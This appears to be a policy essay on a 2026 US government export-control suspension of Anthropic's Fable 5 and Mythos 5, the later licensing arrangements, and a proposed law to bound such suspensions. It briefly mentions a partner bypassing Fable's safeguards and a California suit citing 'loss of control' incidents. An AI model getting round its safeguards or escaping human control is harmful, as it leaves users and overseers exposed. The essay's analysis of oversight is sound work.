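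Ten days later, the government used a different power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Export law covers technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before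 used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Using a model may not count as an export, which weakens the legal case for applying export controls. When a customer sends Claude a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but restricted foreigners from every country. It concludes that the legal backing is novel and uncertain.

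The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, there is good reason to suspect that it treated Anthropic differently, though the danger may still have been real.

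### From a voluntary system to permission

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so the next company has no clear guidance.

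Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. It did so at the government's request, without waiting for a letter. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. That inference is reasonable, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

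The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, leaving it unclear which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

Secrecy makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or who approves a model from a company his family has invested in while delaying a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened. But outsiders would struggle to find out, and the excluded party or company might never learn why it had to wait.

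### Does oversight just move power to officials?

80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power, even as it makes it harder for a company to do so. What happened in June supports this objection. In one evening, a few officials cut off users' access to one of the world's most capable models, and the company had no public standard to appeal to.

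The same events also show that the lack of an AI law does not protect developers. Officials used export rules written for other technologies, just as Hegseth had used purchasing laws against Anthropic in March. A government that wants to pressure a developer will usually find some existing power to use, so a law that defines and limits the power to suspend a model could leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

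Critics with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to legislate, as do Rozenshtein and the Atlantic Council. Amodei had also argued, days before the letter arrived, that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. A law that divided this authority could work as follows:

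1. Congress defines the dangers that justify suspending a model, and the rules apply to every developer.
2. Independent assessors test the model. Neither the developer nor the president chooses or pays them, and they report to Congress and the courts as well as to the agency.
3. An agency can suspend the model immediately, but it must publish its reasons, leaving out only dangerous details.
4. The suspension ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it, and the government has to prove its case.

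Under such a law, the government would have had to convince a judge by 26 June to keep Fable 5 offline. The judge could have asked whether GPT-5.5 had the same abilities and, if so, why it was still available. A real emergency order could still have taken effect on the first evening.

The last step has a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected by the First Amendment. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

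The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a suspension. But since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has generally been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A suspension that expires automatically is safer because it ends unless the president persuades someone to continue it.

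Courts are an imperfect check too. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and the two courts that considered the Pentagon's case against Anthropic disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. State governments can also check AI power, since the president does not control them. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents.

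Even a well-designed power to suspend public access would not restrain a developer that kept its strongest model for itself. The June order offers the government access to models before their release, but a company could use a model for research, lobbying or hacking without ever releasing it. Legislators would have to give assessors a right to examine internal models and how they are used, and make it illegal for developers to dismiss assessors for what they find.
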